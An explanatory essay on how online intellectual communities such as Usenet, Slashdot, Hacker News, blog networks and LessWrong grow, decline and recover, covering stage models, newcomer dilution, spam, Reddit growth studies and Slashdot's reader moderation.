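# How online intellectual communities grow, decline and recover: LessWrong compared with Usenet, Slashdot, Hacker News and blog networks

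## Five kinds of online community and what is meant by their life cycle

An online intellectual community is a group of people who meet on the internet mainly to discuss ideas in writing. Usenet, which began in 1980, was the first large one. Slashdot, Hacker News and networks of personal blogs followed from the late 1990s onwards, and LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, opened in 2009. Long-time participants tend to tell a similar story, in which a small group of early members sets the tone, newcomers arrive, some of the best writers leave, and the place fades, splits or recovers. Researchers and essayists have turned that story into models with named stages. How well the models hold depends on how each community worked and on what one counts as decline. It also depends on separating the venue (a particular site or channel) from the community (the people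 who use it), since people can leave a site and keep talking to each other elsewhere.

### The five communities

Usenet was a discussion system with no owner. Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis of Duke University thought of it in 1979, and it was running a year later. Messages were grouped by topic into newsgroups. Each participating computer kept a copy of the newsgroups it carried and passed new messages to its neighbours until they had reached the whole network. Anyone with an account on one of those machines could post. An administrator could delete only the local copy of a message. A "cancel" message could in principle withdraw a post everywhere, but these were so easy to forge that many administrators ignored them. A minority of newsgroups had a moderator who approved each message before it went out. Readers subscribed to the newsgroups they wanted and read whatever had arrived, which was not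 ranked by quality. The universities and companies that owned the machines paid to run them, and later internet providers did so out of their customers' fees. In late 1983 the network carried about 50 messages a day, few enough for one person to read them all. That had long been impossible by the time America Online connected its subscribers in the 1990s.

Slashdot is a technology news site that Rob Malda started in 1997. Readers sent in links with a short write-up, and editors chose which to put on the front page, newest first. For most of the site's history, anybody could then comment, with or without an account. The editors deleted very little. The software gave some readers a few points to raise or lower the scores of other people's comments, and each reader set a score below which the site hid comments. Bad comments therefore stayed on the site, but few people saw them. Advertising funded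 Slashdot, along with the companies that owned it after Malda sold it.

Hacker News is a link forum that Paul Graham launched in 2007 at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he had co-founded. Anyone can register and submit a link or a question. Members vote on submissions, and the front page ranks them by votes and age. The commonly quoted formula for the score is $(p-1)/(t+2)^{1.8}$, where $p$ is the number of points and $t$ is the hours since posting. A link with 101 points after ten hours scores about 1.1, so it ranks below a link with 11 points after one hour, which scores about 1.4. Members can flag a post, and enough flags will hide it. A very small staff can remove, demote or restore anything. Y Combinator pays for the site and uses it to advertise jobs at companies it has invested in.

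A blog network consists of separately owned sites whose authors link to one another, answer one another's posts and comment on one another's pages. It has no common software or membership list. Anyone can join by starting a blog, though finding readers is harder. Each author can delete any comment on their own site but has no control over other sites. Readers follow links, subscribe to feeds that collect new posts, or arrive from a search engine. The authors pay for their own hosting, which costs little, and some earn it back from advertising or subscriptions. A single blog may have several authors. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most of the writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began, the blog started in November 2006 and one of its earliest snapshots listed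 21 contributors. Histories of "rationalist" blogging, such as *rat traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, usually start with the blog's comments section.

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with posts from Overcoming Bias, and members could post on the new site from 5 March. Anyone can open an account, but according to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators review each new member's first post or comment and may reject it. They put posts of lasting and general interest on the front page, which uses the same ranking formula as Hacker News, and keep divisive topics and community news in a category that readers have to switch on. About three posts a week go out by email to more than 30,000 subscribers. Donors fund the site, and three grant-makers had given LessWrong and its parent organisation about $5 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism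 movement: the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, wrote in December 2025 that many of its institutional funders had since stopped or cut their grants. It needed about $2 million for the coming year and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for that appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 in June 2026.

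AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. LessWrong matters to the field because Yudkowsky wanted the site to produce people who could do this research, according to LessWrong's wiki page on its history. It also matters because its staff run the AI Alignment Forum, a narrower site for specialists, and posts on that forum automatically appear on LessWrong.

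### Karma, moderation and the few who write

Three of the five, Slashdot, Hacker News and LessWrong, keep a running score, called karma, of the votes each member's posts have received. In an example from the EA Forum's help pages, a post with one upvote (worth 1), three strong upvotes (worth 2 each) and one downvote (worth −1) has 6 karma from 5 votes. On LessWrong, members with more karma cast heavier votes. Members with 50 karma can delete comments under posts in their personal section, and those with 2,000 can also do so on the front page. The software slows down people whose posts attract many downvotes. Earlier members therefore have extra weight in judging newcomers, which protects the community's standards from a sudden crowd but protects the early members' blind spots just as well.

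Moderation means deciding what other people get to see. In staff moderation, a few appointed people approve, demote or remove posts and users. In reader moderation, ordinary members sort posts using votes or rationed points. Few communities rely on only one of these. Hacker News combines votes with a staff, and LessWrong does too, but also lets authors moderate the comments on their own posts. Some Usenet newsgroups had moderators, while in the others each reader filtered posts alone.

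Most members of any such community are lurkers, who read but do not write. A small minority, the core contributors, write most of what the others read. Cunha, Jurgens and colleagues (2019), in *Are All Successful Communities Alike?*, found that subreddits, the user-created forums within Reddit, tended to do better later if members' contributions were more uneven in the early days. They measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and 1 when one person writes everything. They take the finding to mean that a new forum needs a few committed people to keep it going until enough others arrive, though the data are correlations and cannot show that those few caused the success. If this interpretation is right, a forum with fifty thousand readers may depend on thirty people, and the departure of ten of them would hardly show in the membership figures.

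### Two accounts of the stages

Writers on online communities use "life cycle" to mean a series of stages that communities typically pass through in order, together with some force that moves them from one stage to the next. The force matters most, because without it a list of stages is only a way of dividing up a community's history afterwards.

Iriberri and Leroy (2009), in *A Life-Cycle Perspective on Online Community Success*, narrowed 1,167 publications to 27 empirical studies and five conceptual or practical works on what makes online communities succeed, and used these to build a five-stage model. At inception, someone needs information, company or support and has a rough idea of a place that would provide it. Creation begins once the software is in place and the first members start talking and inviting others. During growth, members develop a common vocabulary and rules of etiquette,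 and settle into roles as leaders, helpers or lurkers. A mature community needs more formal organisation, with explicit regulations, rewards for contributors, and subgroups. The last stage, death, happens to communities with too few participants, poor or disorganised content, and members who do not stay.

Iriberri and Leroy attribute the change to members' needs, which shift as membership grows. A dozen people need a clear purpose and hardly any rules. Several thousand cannot read everything the others write, so they need smaller groups and someone to run them. The model is mainly a guide to which features builders should add at each stage. Iriberri and Leroy took the stage names from the standard sequence for developing an information system, and they left it to future research to test whether following their order makes a community more successful. The model explains little about decline,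 because the conditions they list for a forum's death, poor participation and transient membership, are close to being the death itself.

In *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's best-known early writers, tried to explain why movements that begin in high spirits end in quarrels. His theory is modelled on Peter Turchin's work on the rise and fall of civilisations and has four phases. In the precycle, a few people do something odd because they love it, without expecting any reward. In the growth phase, the movement becomes popular, and anyone with a little talent can write something new, start its first newsletter or host its first conference. In the phase Alexander calls involution, most of the good ideas and useful positions are taken. Ambitious newcomers who expected to rise can do so only at someone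 else's expense, so they attack the leadership or found breakaway groups. In the postcycle, the people who wanted easy status stop coming, and the movement settles down as either a set of established institutions or a small hobby.

The cycle depends on how much status members can gain without taking it from others. Alexander compares subcultures to Ponzi schemes, in which early investors profit from later ones. If membership doubles every six months and nobody leaves, a member is senior to three-quarters of the group after one year and fifteen-sixteenths after two. While the group grows this way, everyone can expect to rise and has little reason to fight, but when growth stops, the newest members have no one below them.

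Alexander was answering an older essay, David Chapman's *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution*, which attributes the decline of subcultures to their popularity. In Chapman's account, outsiders invade a subculture as soon as it becomes interesting, and together they ruin it. Some are "mops", who come for the fun, and others are "sociopaths". Alexander reports that he has seen many subcultures sour but has never noticed such an influx. In his experience, the people stayed as decent as before but grew more desperate. Chapman's account implies that a community should be careful whom it lets in, while Alexander's implies that screening newcomers will not help much and that the community needs fresh problems for them to work on.

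### Do communities have a life cycle at all?

The life-cycle metaphor comes from biology, where it works because members of a species age on roughly the same schedule. Websites have no such schedule. Their owners can replace the software, their members can turn over completely, and there is no age at which forums generally die. Usenet's servers are still exchanging messages after 46 years. Neither model treats age as a cause. One explains change by size and the other by opportunity, and a forum can meet a rush of newcomers or run out of fresh topics in its second year or its twentieth.

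Most online communities fail too early to go through a life cycle, so the stage models describe exceptions. Cunha and colleagues found that only 5% of the subreddits that users created in 2014 attracted ten participants within three months.

Some venues also recover. LessWrong's activity peaked in 2011–13 and reached its low point in 2016–17, before a new team relaunched it. By November 2024 activity was four to five times the 2017 level and about twice the old peak, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Almost twice as many people visited in 2025 as in earlier years. This recovery is consistent with Iriberri and Leroy's model, in which the cycle is iterative and a mature community can thrive for a long time, change course or die. However, the model does not help predict which of these will happen.

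Another problem is that the stages are identified in hindsight, and writers disagree about how many there are. Iriberri and Leroy count five, and the earlier authors they cite count three, four or five. *A Community Membership Life Cycle Model* (2010) reports that the consultant Jeremiah Owyang arrived at seven after interviewing 17 people. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *All happy online communities are alike* (2021), credits Iriberri and Leroy with four stages, the last being "mitosis (or death)". The counts would not vary so much if the boundaries were clear in the data. The boundaries are no clearer to people living through the events. Among their examples of success measured by size, Iriberri and Leroy give MySpace's 70 million active members in 2007, compared with 39 million for Facebook, which overtook MySpace within about two years.

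Alexander's theory has the same problem when applied to his own community, the rationalist movement. In *Highlights From The Comments On Subcultures*, a reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the movement's growth to 2010–2016, its involution to 2017–2020 and its postcycle to the years since. LessWrong, the movement's main venue, lost most of its activity during the supposed growth phase and had its busiest years during the supposed postcycle. This is probably because the dates describe the movement and not the site, and the movement was spreading through other blogs and the San Francisco Bay Area while the site emptied. The stages therefore fit only if one chooses the right thing to measure.

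One reader objected that the theory is a truism, since anything that was ever popular must have started small, grown and then stopped growing. Alexander answered that the theory also claims the mood shifts from mutual admiration to infighting, which is not true by definition. He predicted that relations would worsen among the "postrationalists", a loose online circle who in 2022 still seemed delighted with one another. This is a real prediction, although he gave no date or measure for it. Another reader complained that any behaviour can be explained by status. Alexander's reply to this is more useful than the original essay, because he describes what status feels like from inside: people answer your comments, take your feedback seriously and give you the positions you apply for. These can be counted, and if the theory is right, newcomers' posts should start to draw fewer replies before the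 quarrels begin.

The stages are therefore weak evidence of anything. The proposed causes, such as crowding, closed opportunities and the wrong newcomers, are better candidates for testing because each could affect some communities and not others.

### Four things that "decline" can mean

To test a proposed cause of decline, we need to know what kind of decline it is supposed to produce. People who say that a community is in decline may mean that it has fewer readers, fewer writers, worse writing or less influence on outsiders. A hypothetical forum for statisticians shows how easily one of these can happen without the others.

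| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers per month | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| People who post | 200 | 120 |
| Posts per month | 400 | 240 |
| Share of posts that experts find worth keeping | 20% | 30% |
| Official reports citing the forum, per year | 9 | 2 |

The number of readers has quadrupled because search engines now send people to the forum's old answers. The number of writers has fallen by two-fifths because beginners prefer to ask their questions in a chat group. Their departure has raised the share of good posts by half, but the number of good posts has fallen from 80 a month to 72, so whether quality has improved depends on the measure. The government statisticians who used to pick up ideas there have moved to a private mailing list, and citations of the forum have stopped. An advertiser and a founder could both read these figures correctly and still disagree about whether the forum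 was dying.

In real communities too, one measure of success only partly predicts another. Cunha and colleagues compared several measures across subreddits: growth in members, the proportion who return from one month to the next, the volume of posts and comments, and survival, defined as the share of two years' activity that fell in the last three months. All the measures were positively correlated, but the rank correlations ranged from 0.86, between growth in commenters and the number of comments, down to 0.34, between survival and the number of comments. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the subreddits in the same order.) A busy subreddit was only a little more likely to last than a quiet one. One subreddit ran a monthly lottery that people entered by leaving a comment, so it drew crowds who seldom came back. Another, where members wrote stories to go with pictures, stayed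 small but kept its members. These measures all count activity and leave out the quality and influence of the writing.

Counts of activity can be badly misleading. Usenet's traffic grew from about 554,000 posts a day in January 1998 to about 400 million in February 2024 because of file-sharing, while people largely stopped using it for discussion. At LessWrong in 2025, visits rose and new submissions more than tripled, but according to Lightcone Infrastructure, much of the new material broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

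Influence is the hardest of the four to measure. Lightcone Infrastructure claims that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, so it calls for caution. Even if it is accurate, it may reflect the site's past more than its present, since someone who read LessWrong as a student in 2011 may be running a laboratory in 2025. A venue's influence can therefore keep growing for years after its best writers have left, and a young venue with excellent writers may have almost no influence.

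## Dilution by newcomers: what happened to Usenet, and whether growth ruins a community

The oldest explanation for the decline of online communities is that too many people joined too quickly. Dilution happens when newcomers arrive faster than they learn a community's norms, so the share of members who know and follow those norms falls. Usenet is the standard example. Its users coined "Eternal September" for an unending flow of newcomers, and people on other sites still use the phrase when many newcomers arrive. But Usenet also suffered from spam, file sharing, rising costs and competition from the web, most of which would have hurt it even if every newcomer had followed its norms.

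### From a yearly September to a permanent one

North American universities gave new students internet accounts every September. Many found Usenet and began asking questions that the regulars had answered dozens of times, forwarding chain letters and ignoring the etiquette. Volunteers kept files of frequently asked questions for them. Within a few months most of the students had either learned the customs or lost interest. According to the entry *The September that never ended* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, these yearly intakes were small enough for Usenet to absorb.

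Then commercial online services began to connect their customers to the network. Delphi was the first national service to do so, in early 1993, according to *net.wars* (Grossman, 1997), a journalist's history of the period and the source for much of what follows. Delphi had about 100,000 subscribers, few compared with the annual intake of students. America Online (AOL) followed in 1994 with about a million, the largest single group of new users the network had ever taken in.

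Driscoll (2023), in *Do we misremember Eternal September?*, points out that AOL did not open its connection to Usenet until 28 February 1994. The popular story, which the Jargon File helped to spread, is that AOL's customers arrived in September 1993 and ruined Usenet. In January 1994, before AOL connected, Dave Fischer wrote in a newsgroup about computer folklore that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". Nobody in that conversation mentioned AOL, though several people recalled earlier panics about other networks. The regulars were therefore complaining about Usenet's decline before the biggest group of newcomers had arrived, so their complaints are weak evidence of what those newcomers did.

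Some of the bad behaviour was also due mainly to AOL's software and pricing, so teaching newcomers etiquette would not have fixed it. The software made it hard to quote the message one was answering. It did not show new posts immediately, so people assumed that their posts had failed and sent them again. Grossman called AOL's customers "software-disadvantaged". They also paid by the minute while they read, which discouraged them from studying a newsgroup before joining in.

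The regulars were not keen to teach newcomers either. They sent AOL's customers abusive replies, and some blocked every message from an AOL address. According to Grossman, they would tell a newcomer who asked a common question to read the file of answers, but probably wouldn't tell him how to find it. The old days may also have been less good than people remember. Boing Boing (2015) quotes Fischer as saying that his memories of an enlightened Usenet are mostly "heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias".

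### Spam and the defences against it

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Arizona, advertised in every Usenet newsgroup they could find, offering paid help with a US visa lottery that was free to enter. Usenet's cross-posting feature let a single copy of a message appear in many newsgroups, but they used a program that posted a separate copy to each one, about 10,000 copies in all by Grossman's estimate. At 1.5 kilobytes each, the copies took up 15 megabytes on every server that carried all the groups, when all of Usenet amounted to about 40 megabytes a day. Readers' software could not identify the copies as duplicates, so somebody who followed twenty newsgroups saw the advertisement twenty times. Angry replies repeatedly crashed the servers of the lawyers' internet provider.

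Many people imitated Canter and Siegel. Spam was a different problem from the Eternal September, though people often group the two together. Canter and Siegel knew Usenet's norms and didn't care about them. They said they had been online for more than ten years, and their later book lists the rules fairly accurately before dismissing them. Usenet would still have had spam if every newcomer had learned the etiquette perfectly.

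Many users defended themselves with a "kill file", a list of authors and subjects for their software to hide. This helped whoever maintained the list, but newcomers still saw the unfiltered newsgroup and learned from it. Grossman thought moderated newsgroups worked, but moderation took a lot of one person's time and made it harder to get a quick answer.

Other volunteers, the best known of whom used the name Cancelmoose, removed advertisements by forging cancel messages. To avoid censorship, they ignored what a message was about and generally counted it as spam if it went to more than twenty newsgroups on unrelated topics, or if somebody posted many copies to one newsgroup in a short time. They published logs of what they had cancelled. They identified about 100,000 spam messages in October 1995 and 275,000 a year later. If a provider did nothing about its spammers, administrators could impose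 the "Usenet Death Penalty" and cancel or ignore everything that came from that provider. In 1998 some well-known users started a second network, Usenet II, whose member sites had to follow rules against spam.

All these measures dealt with messages already sent or with whole providers. Nobody could ban a person from Usenet, because a spammer who lost one account could open another elsewhere. Providers competing for customers made signing up quick, so a spammer had often finished posting before anyone checked the credit card number. Spammers also collected email addresses from posts, and a growing number of people stopped posting in public for fear of junk mail. Others moved their conversations to mailing lists, which were harder for newcomers to find.

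### How the discussion moved away

Discussion on Usenet began to shrink in the late 1990s, four or five years after the September that never ended. During those years, Grossman was still checking a tennis newsgroup every day for results and for reports from people who had been at the matches.

By then the web offered sites that were easier to use and whose owners could delete spam and ban spammers. AOL closed its Usenet service in early 2005, explaining that customers preferred blogs, chat and web forums. Driscoll argues that hostility in the newsgroups had also driven newcomers to build communities on the web instead. If so, Usenet declined partly because it failed to keep newcomers, which is almost the opposite of the usual complaint that newcomers ruined it.

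Meanwhile, Usenet was becoming a way to distribute files. In January 1998 the average post was about 23 kilobytes, roughly fifteen times the size of Canter and Siegel's advertisement, so files must already have made up most of the volume. By February 2024 the average was around 750 kilobytes. Internet providers were paying to store more and more data, much of it pirated, for a service that fewer of their customers wanted. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, pressed the big American providers over child pornography, and several dropped some or all newsgroups. Some observers suspected the providers welcomed the excuse. AT&T and Verizon stopped offering Usenet altogether in 2009. Duke University, where Usenet began, switched off its server in 2010, citing low use and rising costs. Google's web service for reading and posting to newsgroups stopped carrying new messages in 2024.

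In 2026 specialist companies sell access to Usenet, mostly to people who share files, and the 25 most popular newsgroups all carry files. Some discussion groups are still active, and free servers such as Eternal-September.org carry them.

Nobody measured how well people on Usenet kept its norms before and after 1993, so we can't say exactly how much of this was due to dilution. Dilution alone would have left the newsgroups crowded with people having bad conversations, but the newsgroups emptied. Dilution can explain that only if the bad conversations drove the regulars away. This probably happened in some newsgroups, but spam drove regulars away too, and the web would have attracted people from even a well-behaved Usenet. File sharing and its costs explain why the providers shut down their servers, although much of the discussion had gone by then. Dilution was probably a real cause of the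 misery of 1993 to 1996 and a minor cause of the decline that followed.

### The dilution argument step by step

Usenet is only one case, and a confusing one. The general argument behind the Eternal September runs as follows:

1. Newcomers do not know the community's norms.
2. The regulars can teach only a limited number of newcomers in any month.
3. Newcomers whom nobody teaches pick up their habits from whatever they see, including one another's posts.
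4. So if newcomers keep arriving faster than the regulars can teach them, the untaught eventually outnumber the regulars, and the norms disappear.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 regulars and each can teach one newcomer every two months, so together they teach 500 a month. If 1,500 students arrive one September and nobody else joins, the regulars will have taught them all within three months. This is roughly how Usenet worked in the 1980s.

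Now suppose that 600 people arrive every month. That is far fewer than in the September surge, but each month the regulars leave another 100 newcomers untaught. After a year there are 1,200 untaught members, more than there are regulars. A small, steady flow can therefore do more damage than a large, sudden one.

This conclusion assumes that people who have learned the norms never teach anyone. If they all stay and teach at the same rate as the regulars, the forum has 1,500 teachers in the second month, who can teach 750 people. Only 700 people need teaching (600 new arrivals and 100 left over from the first month), so the backlog clears, and from then on the forum has more teachers than it needs.

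Real communities lie between these extremes. Let $R$ be the number of people who teach, $c$ the number of newcomers each of them teaches per month, $s$ the share of taught newcomers who stay and become teachers, and $d$ the share of teachers who leave each month. As long as there are more newcomers than the teachers can handle,

$$R_{\text{next month}} = R\,(1 + sc - d).$$

The number of teachers grows if $sc$ is greater than $d$. With $c = 0.5$ and 3% of teachers leaving each month, this means more than 6% of the taught newcomers must stay to teach. If 10% stay, the number of teachers grows by 2% a month. After about nine months it reaches 1,200, which is enough to teach all 600 monthly arrivals, and the backlog starts to shrink. If only 5% stay, the number of teachers falls and the backlog keeps growing.

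The result changes again if arrivals are increasing. Grossman gives estimates of 30 million internet users in early 1994 and as many as 60 million in early 1997, which is growth of about 2% a month. If a newsgroup's arrivals grew at that rate, it could catch up only if more than 10% of the people it taught stayed to teach others, which is unlikely in a community that insults newcomers.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that regulars can teach only a limited number of newcomers. That is true if they have to correct people one at a time, but a written rule can reach any number of readers, and software can hide a bad post before anyone imitates it.

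### Two studies of sudden growth on Reddit

Reddit provided something close to an experiment. For some years its administrators automatically subscribed every new user to a list of "default" subreddits. When they added a subreddit to the list, it received an enormous number of newcomers that its members had done nothing to attract.

One of these subreddits was NoSleep, where people publish horror stories. It has an unusual and strict rule that commenters must pretend every story is true, so even "nice story" is a violation. NoSleep had grown to about 240,000 subscribers in four years when it became a default on 7 May 2014, and the number doubled in less than a month. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people, including moderators, writers and people who mainly read, about what happened next. The interviewees described no mass departure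 and no great change in the subreddit's character, and one said it had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse".

Kiene and colleagues give three reasons. NoSleep had about a dozen moderators, who agreed on their decisions in a private forum and enforced the rules consistently. When comments broke the pretence, ordinary members hid them by voting them down or reported them to the moderators. Software flagged likely violations, displayed a reminder inside the empty comment box and limited each writer to one story a day. Nearly all of these measures get around the limit on teaching. For example, a newcomer who sees a reminder before typing does not need a regular to correct the comment afterwards.

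After the influx, the moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and banned stories about demons, vampires and other supernatural beings, which annoyed established writers who thought they could handle such material. One writer told the interviewers that he now contributed less. Kiene and colleagues also mention research linking stricter enforcement on Wikipedia to fewer newcomers staying. In the terms of the worked example, strict rules reduce the need for teachers but may also reduce the number of them. The interviews are limited because the people whom the growth had driven away were the hardest to find, and only one of the 12 interviewees called himself a former member.

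Lin, Salehi and colleagues avoided that problem in *Better When It Was Smaller?* (2017) by using the comments themselves. They collected 45.7 million comments written between January 2011 and September 2016 in ten subreddits that became defaults in 2013 or 2014. One of the ten, NotTheOnion, grew from 239,805 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. For each subreddit, the researchers compared the 12 months before it became a default, a six-month transition and the 12 months after the transition.

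The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by 0.35 points during the transition, then rose to 0.30 points above its original level. Complaints about bad posts, which Lin and colleagues identified from a list of phrases, fell by about a tenth of a percentage point from roughly 1.2% of comments. The mix of topics did not become more like that of Reddit as a whole. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments.

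These results favor growth, but the scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Newcomers vote as well as write, so the higher scores may only show that newcomers like one another's comments. Lin and colleagues say they did not separate the votes of old and new members, and that old-timers could have been unhappy without affecting the average. Scores also rose steadily in Facepalm, a similar subreddit that never became a default, so the later recovery may partly reflect a general trend. Such a trend is less likely to explain the temporary dip, because Facepalm had none.

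Lin and colleagues did find one lasting change, which was that members concentrated their comments on a smaller proportion of the posts as a subreddit grew. They measured this by linking any two people who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month. The exponent that describes the distribution of these links falls by about 30% for every tenfold increase in active members, and most of the absolute change comes while a community is still small. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports a related pattern: larger subreddits have a wider spread between light and heavy commenters. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned users to subreddits while keeping each person's number of comments, so a larger group's greater chance of including a few very heavy commenters doesn't fully explain it.

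These findings may not fully apply to a place like LessWrong. The ten subreddits, which Reddit's administrators had picked, covered broad subjects such as television, books and landscape photographs, and keeping landscape photographs on topic is easier than maintaining a standard of argument. The size of a community also matters. Chan and colleagues found that sudden spikes disrupt small communities more than large ones, according to the review of earlier research in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of a subreddit for people fed up with their jobs.

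Communities also change their rules as they grow, which is a further reason for caution. A Reddit user told the interviewers for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) that more users mean stricter rules and moderation. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from 40 people who run subreddits, fan wikis and small social media servers. Growth led them to add rules about quality and spam, while some whose communities were shrinking relaxed theirs to make taking part easier. Studies of growing communities therefore measure the effect of newcomers together with the effect of the defences against them. They show that communities can survive growth if they respond to it, which Usenet had no good way of doing.

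### Too many messages, and members who stop adapting

Growth can cause trouble even if every newcomer knows the norms, because there is more to read. Jones, Ravid and Rafaeli (2004), in *Information Overload and the Message Dynamics of Online Interaction Spaces*, tested this on Usenet, using more than 2.65 million posts to 600 newsgroups over six months. As the volume of discussion became harder to handle, people were more likely to answer simple messages, write simpler replies and stop taking part. Old-timers would probably see this as a fall in standards and blame the newcomers' manners, although the cause is the number of messages. Teaching newcomers better manners would therefore not help, but splitting the group or ranking the posts might.

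Regulars can also stop adapting to their community. In *No Country for Old Members*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues (2013) tracked the vocabulary used on two large beer-reviewing sites. New members adopted the community's current language and helped to spread new expressions. Later they stopped adapting, while the community's language kept changing. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, puts the turning point about a third of the way through a member's time on the site, whether that lasted one year or ten. Both light and heavy contributors tended to leave when they had almost stopped reacting to new language. Nemo (2013), writing on a mailing list about wikis, suggested using this pattern to identify people who were close to leaving.

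This suggests that people who complain that a site has gone downhill may have stopped adapting to its norms, which were always changing. The study cannot show that failing to keep up makes people leave, since those who are already losing interest may stop picking up new words. Changes in beer vocabulary are also harmless, but a forum that gradually stops expecting evidence for claims has lost something, even if the change happens naturally.

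### Why a falling average can mislead

A community isn't necessarily getting worse when its average on some measure of quality falls. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2015) shows this with 1.17 billion Reddit comments from October 2007 to December 2014, using comment length as a rough measure of effort. The average fell from 204 characters in 2008 to 176 in 2014, which made it look as if Reddit's users were becoming lazier.

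They then sorted the users into cohorts according to the year of their first post. These are the averages for three of the cohorts and for everyone:

| Year of comment | Joined 2008 | Joined 2010 | Joined 2012 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 198 | – | – | 204 |
| 2010 | 204 | 184 | – | 193 |
| 2012 | 221 | 197 | 167 | 178 |
| 2014 | 229 | 204 | 172 | 176 |

Each cohort's comments grew longer over time, after a sharp drop in length in the first months that mostly doesn't show in the yearly figures. The overall average still fell, because later cohorts were much larger and generally wrote shorter comments than earlier ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose 100 members write comments averaging 200 characters. The next year their average rises to 210, but 300 people join who average 160. If everyone comments equally often, the overall average falls to 172.5, although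 nobody's comments have become shorter.

This does not refute dilution, because dilution is a change in who is writing. Readers see the average comment, whatever the reason for it. The cohort data do rule out the idea that the old members had become lazy. They also support two steps of the dilution argument. First, each cohort's comments in its first month were about as long as the site's average in the month before, which suggests that newcomers copy what they find. Second, the later cohorts did not catch up. People who joined in 2012 averaged 172 characters in 2014, compared with 204 at the same stage for those who joined in 2008.

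Length is a poor measure of quality, and it doesn't measure effort once newcomers can have an AI write their posts. But the same method would work with better measures, such as experts' ratings of a sample of posts. If the older cohorts hold steady while the newer ones start low and stay low, the problem is dilution. If every cohort gets worse at once, newcomers are not the main cause, and something about the site or its subject has probably changed.

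Barbosa and colleagues found a similar illusion on Reddit, where users seemed to post more the longer they stayed. The average rose because less active users left, and the most active users had been active from the start. This is some evidence against the idea that regulars turn newcomers into valuable members by teaching them. Regulars can teach etiquette, but core contributors may arrive already inclined to write a lot. If so, a community depends heavily on whether such people find it and like it.

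## Keeping standards as numbers grow: Slashdot's reader moderators and Hacker News's staff

Slashdot and Hacker News have owners who can hide a comment or ban a person, which nobody could do across Usenet. To prepare for growth, Slashdot had thousands of its readers sort comments, while Hacker News left the hardest decisions to a tiny staff. Their histories bear on the question the Reddit studies left open of how far a community should go to protect its standards. A community that does too little may lose its best members, but one that does too much may drive away the newcomers who would have replaced them.

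### How Slashdot's readers moderated one another

Rob Malda, who used the name CmdrTaco on the site, built Slashdot's moderation system by trial and error. He recalls in *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999) that the site once received only dozens of comments a day and the staff deleted the annoying ones. When they could no longer keep up, Malda picked about 25 people who could add points to a comment or take them away. Soon there were thousands of comments a day and the 25 could not keep up either, so he chose 400 more from the members whose comments the 25 had rated highly. Several dozen of the 400 abused the power immediately and lost it. Malda decided that he could not supervise so many people, so he let almost everyone moderate occasionally, with very little power each time.

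From 1999 the system worked as follows:

1. Each comment starts with a score, normally 1 for a logged-in member and 0 for someone anonymous. Scores can range from −1 to 5.
2. Every half hour the software counts the new comments and hands out a proportionate number of tokens to eligible readers. A reader who collects enough tokens becomes a moderator, with five points to spend in three days.
3. The moderator spends a point by choosing a word from a list beside a comment. "Insightful" or "Funny" raises the score by one, while "Offtopic" or "Troll" lowers it by one.
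4. Each reader sets a threshold, and the site hides comments that score below it. Anyone who sets it to −1 sees everything.
5. Other members check the moderators' decisions and rate each one fair or unfair. Slashdot calls this metamoderation.

Malda designed most of the details to prevent abuse. Points expired quickly so that people could not save them for a discussion in which they had strong opinions. Nobody could both comment and moderate in the same discussion. When choosing moderators, the software skipped the newest few thousand accounts and people who read the site unusually often or rarely. It also skipped anyone with negative karma, a rating based mainly on how moderators had scored a member's comments. Slashdot shows karma to its owner as a word, from "Terrible" to "Excellent". Members with high karma started their comments at 2, and those with low karma at 0 or −1. The rules for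 who could check moderators' decisions were looser, allowing all but the newest 7.5% of accounts, according to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*.

One limit in the dilution argument is that a fixed group of regulars can deal with only so many newcomers. Slashdot's system avoided this limit because more comments automatically meant more moderators. It also did not need many regulars to correct newcomers, who could learn what the community liked by looking at the scores.

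### Fair, but often too late

*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) tested how well this worked, using the site's records for June and July 2003. Slashdot then had about a third of a million visitors a day, and a typical story drew 257 comments. In those two months, 24,069 people moderated, usually seven comments each. Nearly 8,000 of them posted no comments in that time, so lurkers were doing useful work. Slashdot's paid editors had unlimited points but made only 2.4% of the moderation decisions.

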